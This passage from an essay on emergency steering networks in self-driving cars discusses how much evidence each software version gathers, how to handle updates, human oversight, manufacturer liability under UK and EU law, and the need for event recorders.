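Suppose the carmaker releases a new version every six months. Each version would meet only about 150 demands before being replaced, and 150 successes are only enough evidence that the failure rate is at most 2 per cent. The carmaker would never have enough evidence to show a rate of 0.5 per cent, however long the cars had been on the road.

The emergency network should be separate from the software for everyday driving, which needs frequent changes. It should have its own frozen copy of any perception network it uses. When a fault requires an update, the carmaker can repeat the simulations and fault tests, then run the new version in the background before it takes control. Replaying the recorded emergencies through the new version would recover some of the evidence lost with the update, as long as developers had not used those recordings for training. The old version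 should stay available in case the new one turns out worse.

Online adaptation would make this evidence much weaker, because a success in one car would say little about the next.

### Who answers when nobody could supervise?

Grosvenor and colleagues find five requirements in recent guidance for AI in nuclear power, aviation and space, including that a human must keep the authority to override the system. The AI Act likewise requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An unconscious driver cannot oversee the system, and a passenger in the back may not be able to reach the controls. Remote staff could help after the car has stopped, but a lane change at motorway speed is over before they could understand the scene.

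People can still exercise control before and after the emergency. Engineers choose the operating limits and the failure rate, an authority approves them, and either can withdraw the function if its record is poor. Responsibility for the manoeuvre should follow those decisions, so a carmaker that decided to let the network steer when nobody could correct it should answer for how it steers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires an authorised company to answer for how a self-driving car drives.

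The driver may still be responsible for earlier choices, such as driving against medical advice or covering the camera. A warning in the manual to "supervise at all times" should not shift blame for the manoeuvre to the driver, since the function exists for people who cannot supervise.

Failing to rescue someone also differs from harming someone who was safe. If the network does nothing and the car crashes much as it would have without the function, the carmaker can argue that it promised only to reduce the risk. That defence does not work if the network steers into a motorcyclist in the next lane, who never agreed to the trade-off and gained nothing from it.

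A new EU directive on product liability makes such claims easier. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. Injured people do not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if it refuses.

Without a recording, nobody can tell a failed rescue from a dangerous takeover. The car should store what the driver monitor detected, which warnings it gave, which software version was running, what the network planned and when the backup intervened. Investigators should get this record without the carmaker's permission. Otherwise the cause of a crash may stay hidden from the public, as it has in the two fatal crashes involving stationary Teslas.
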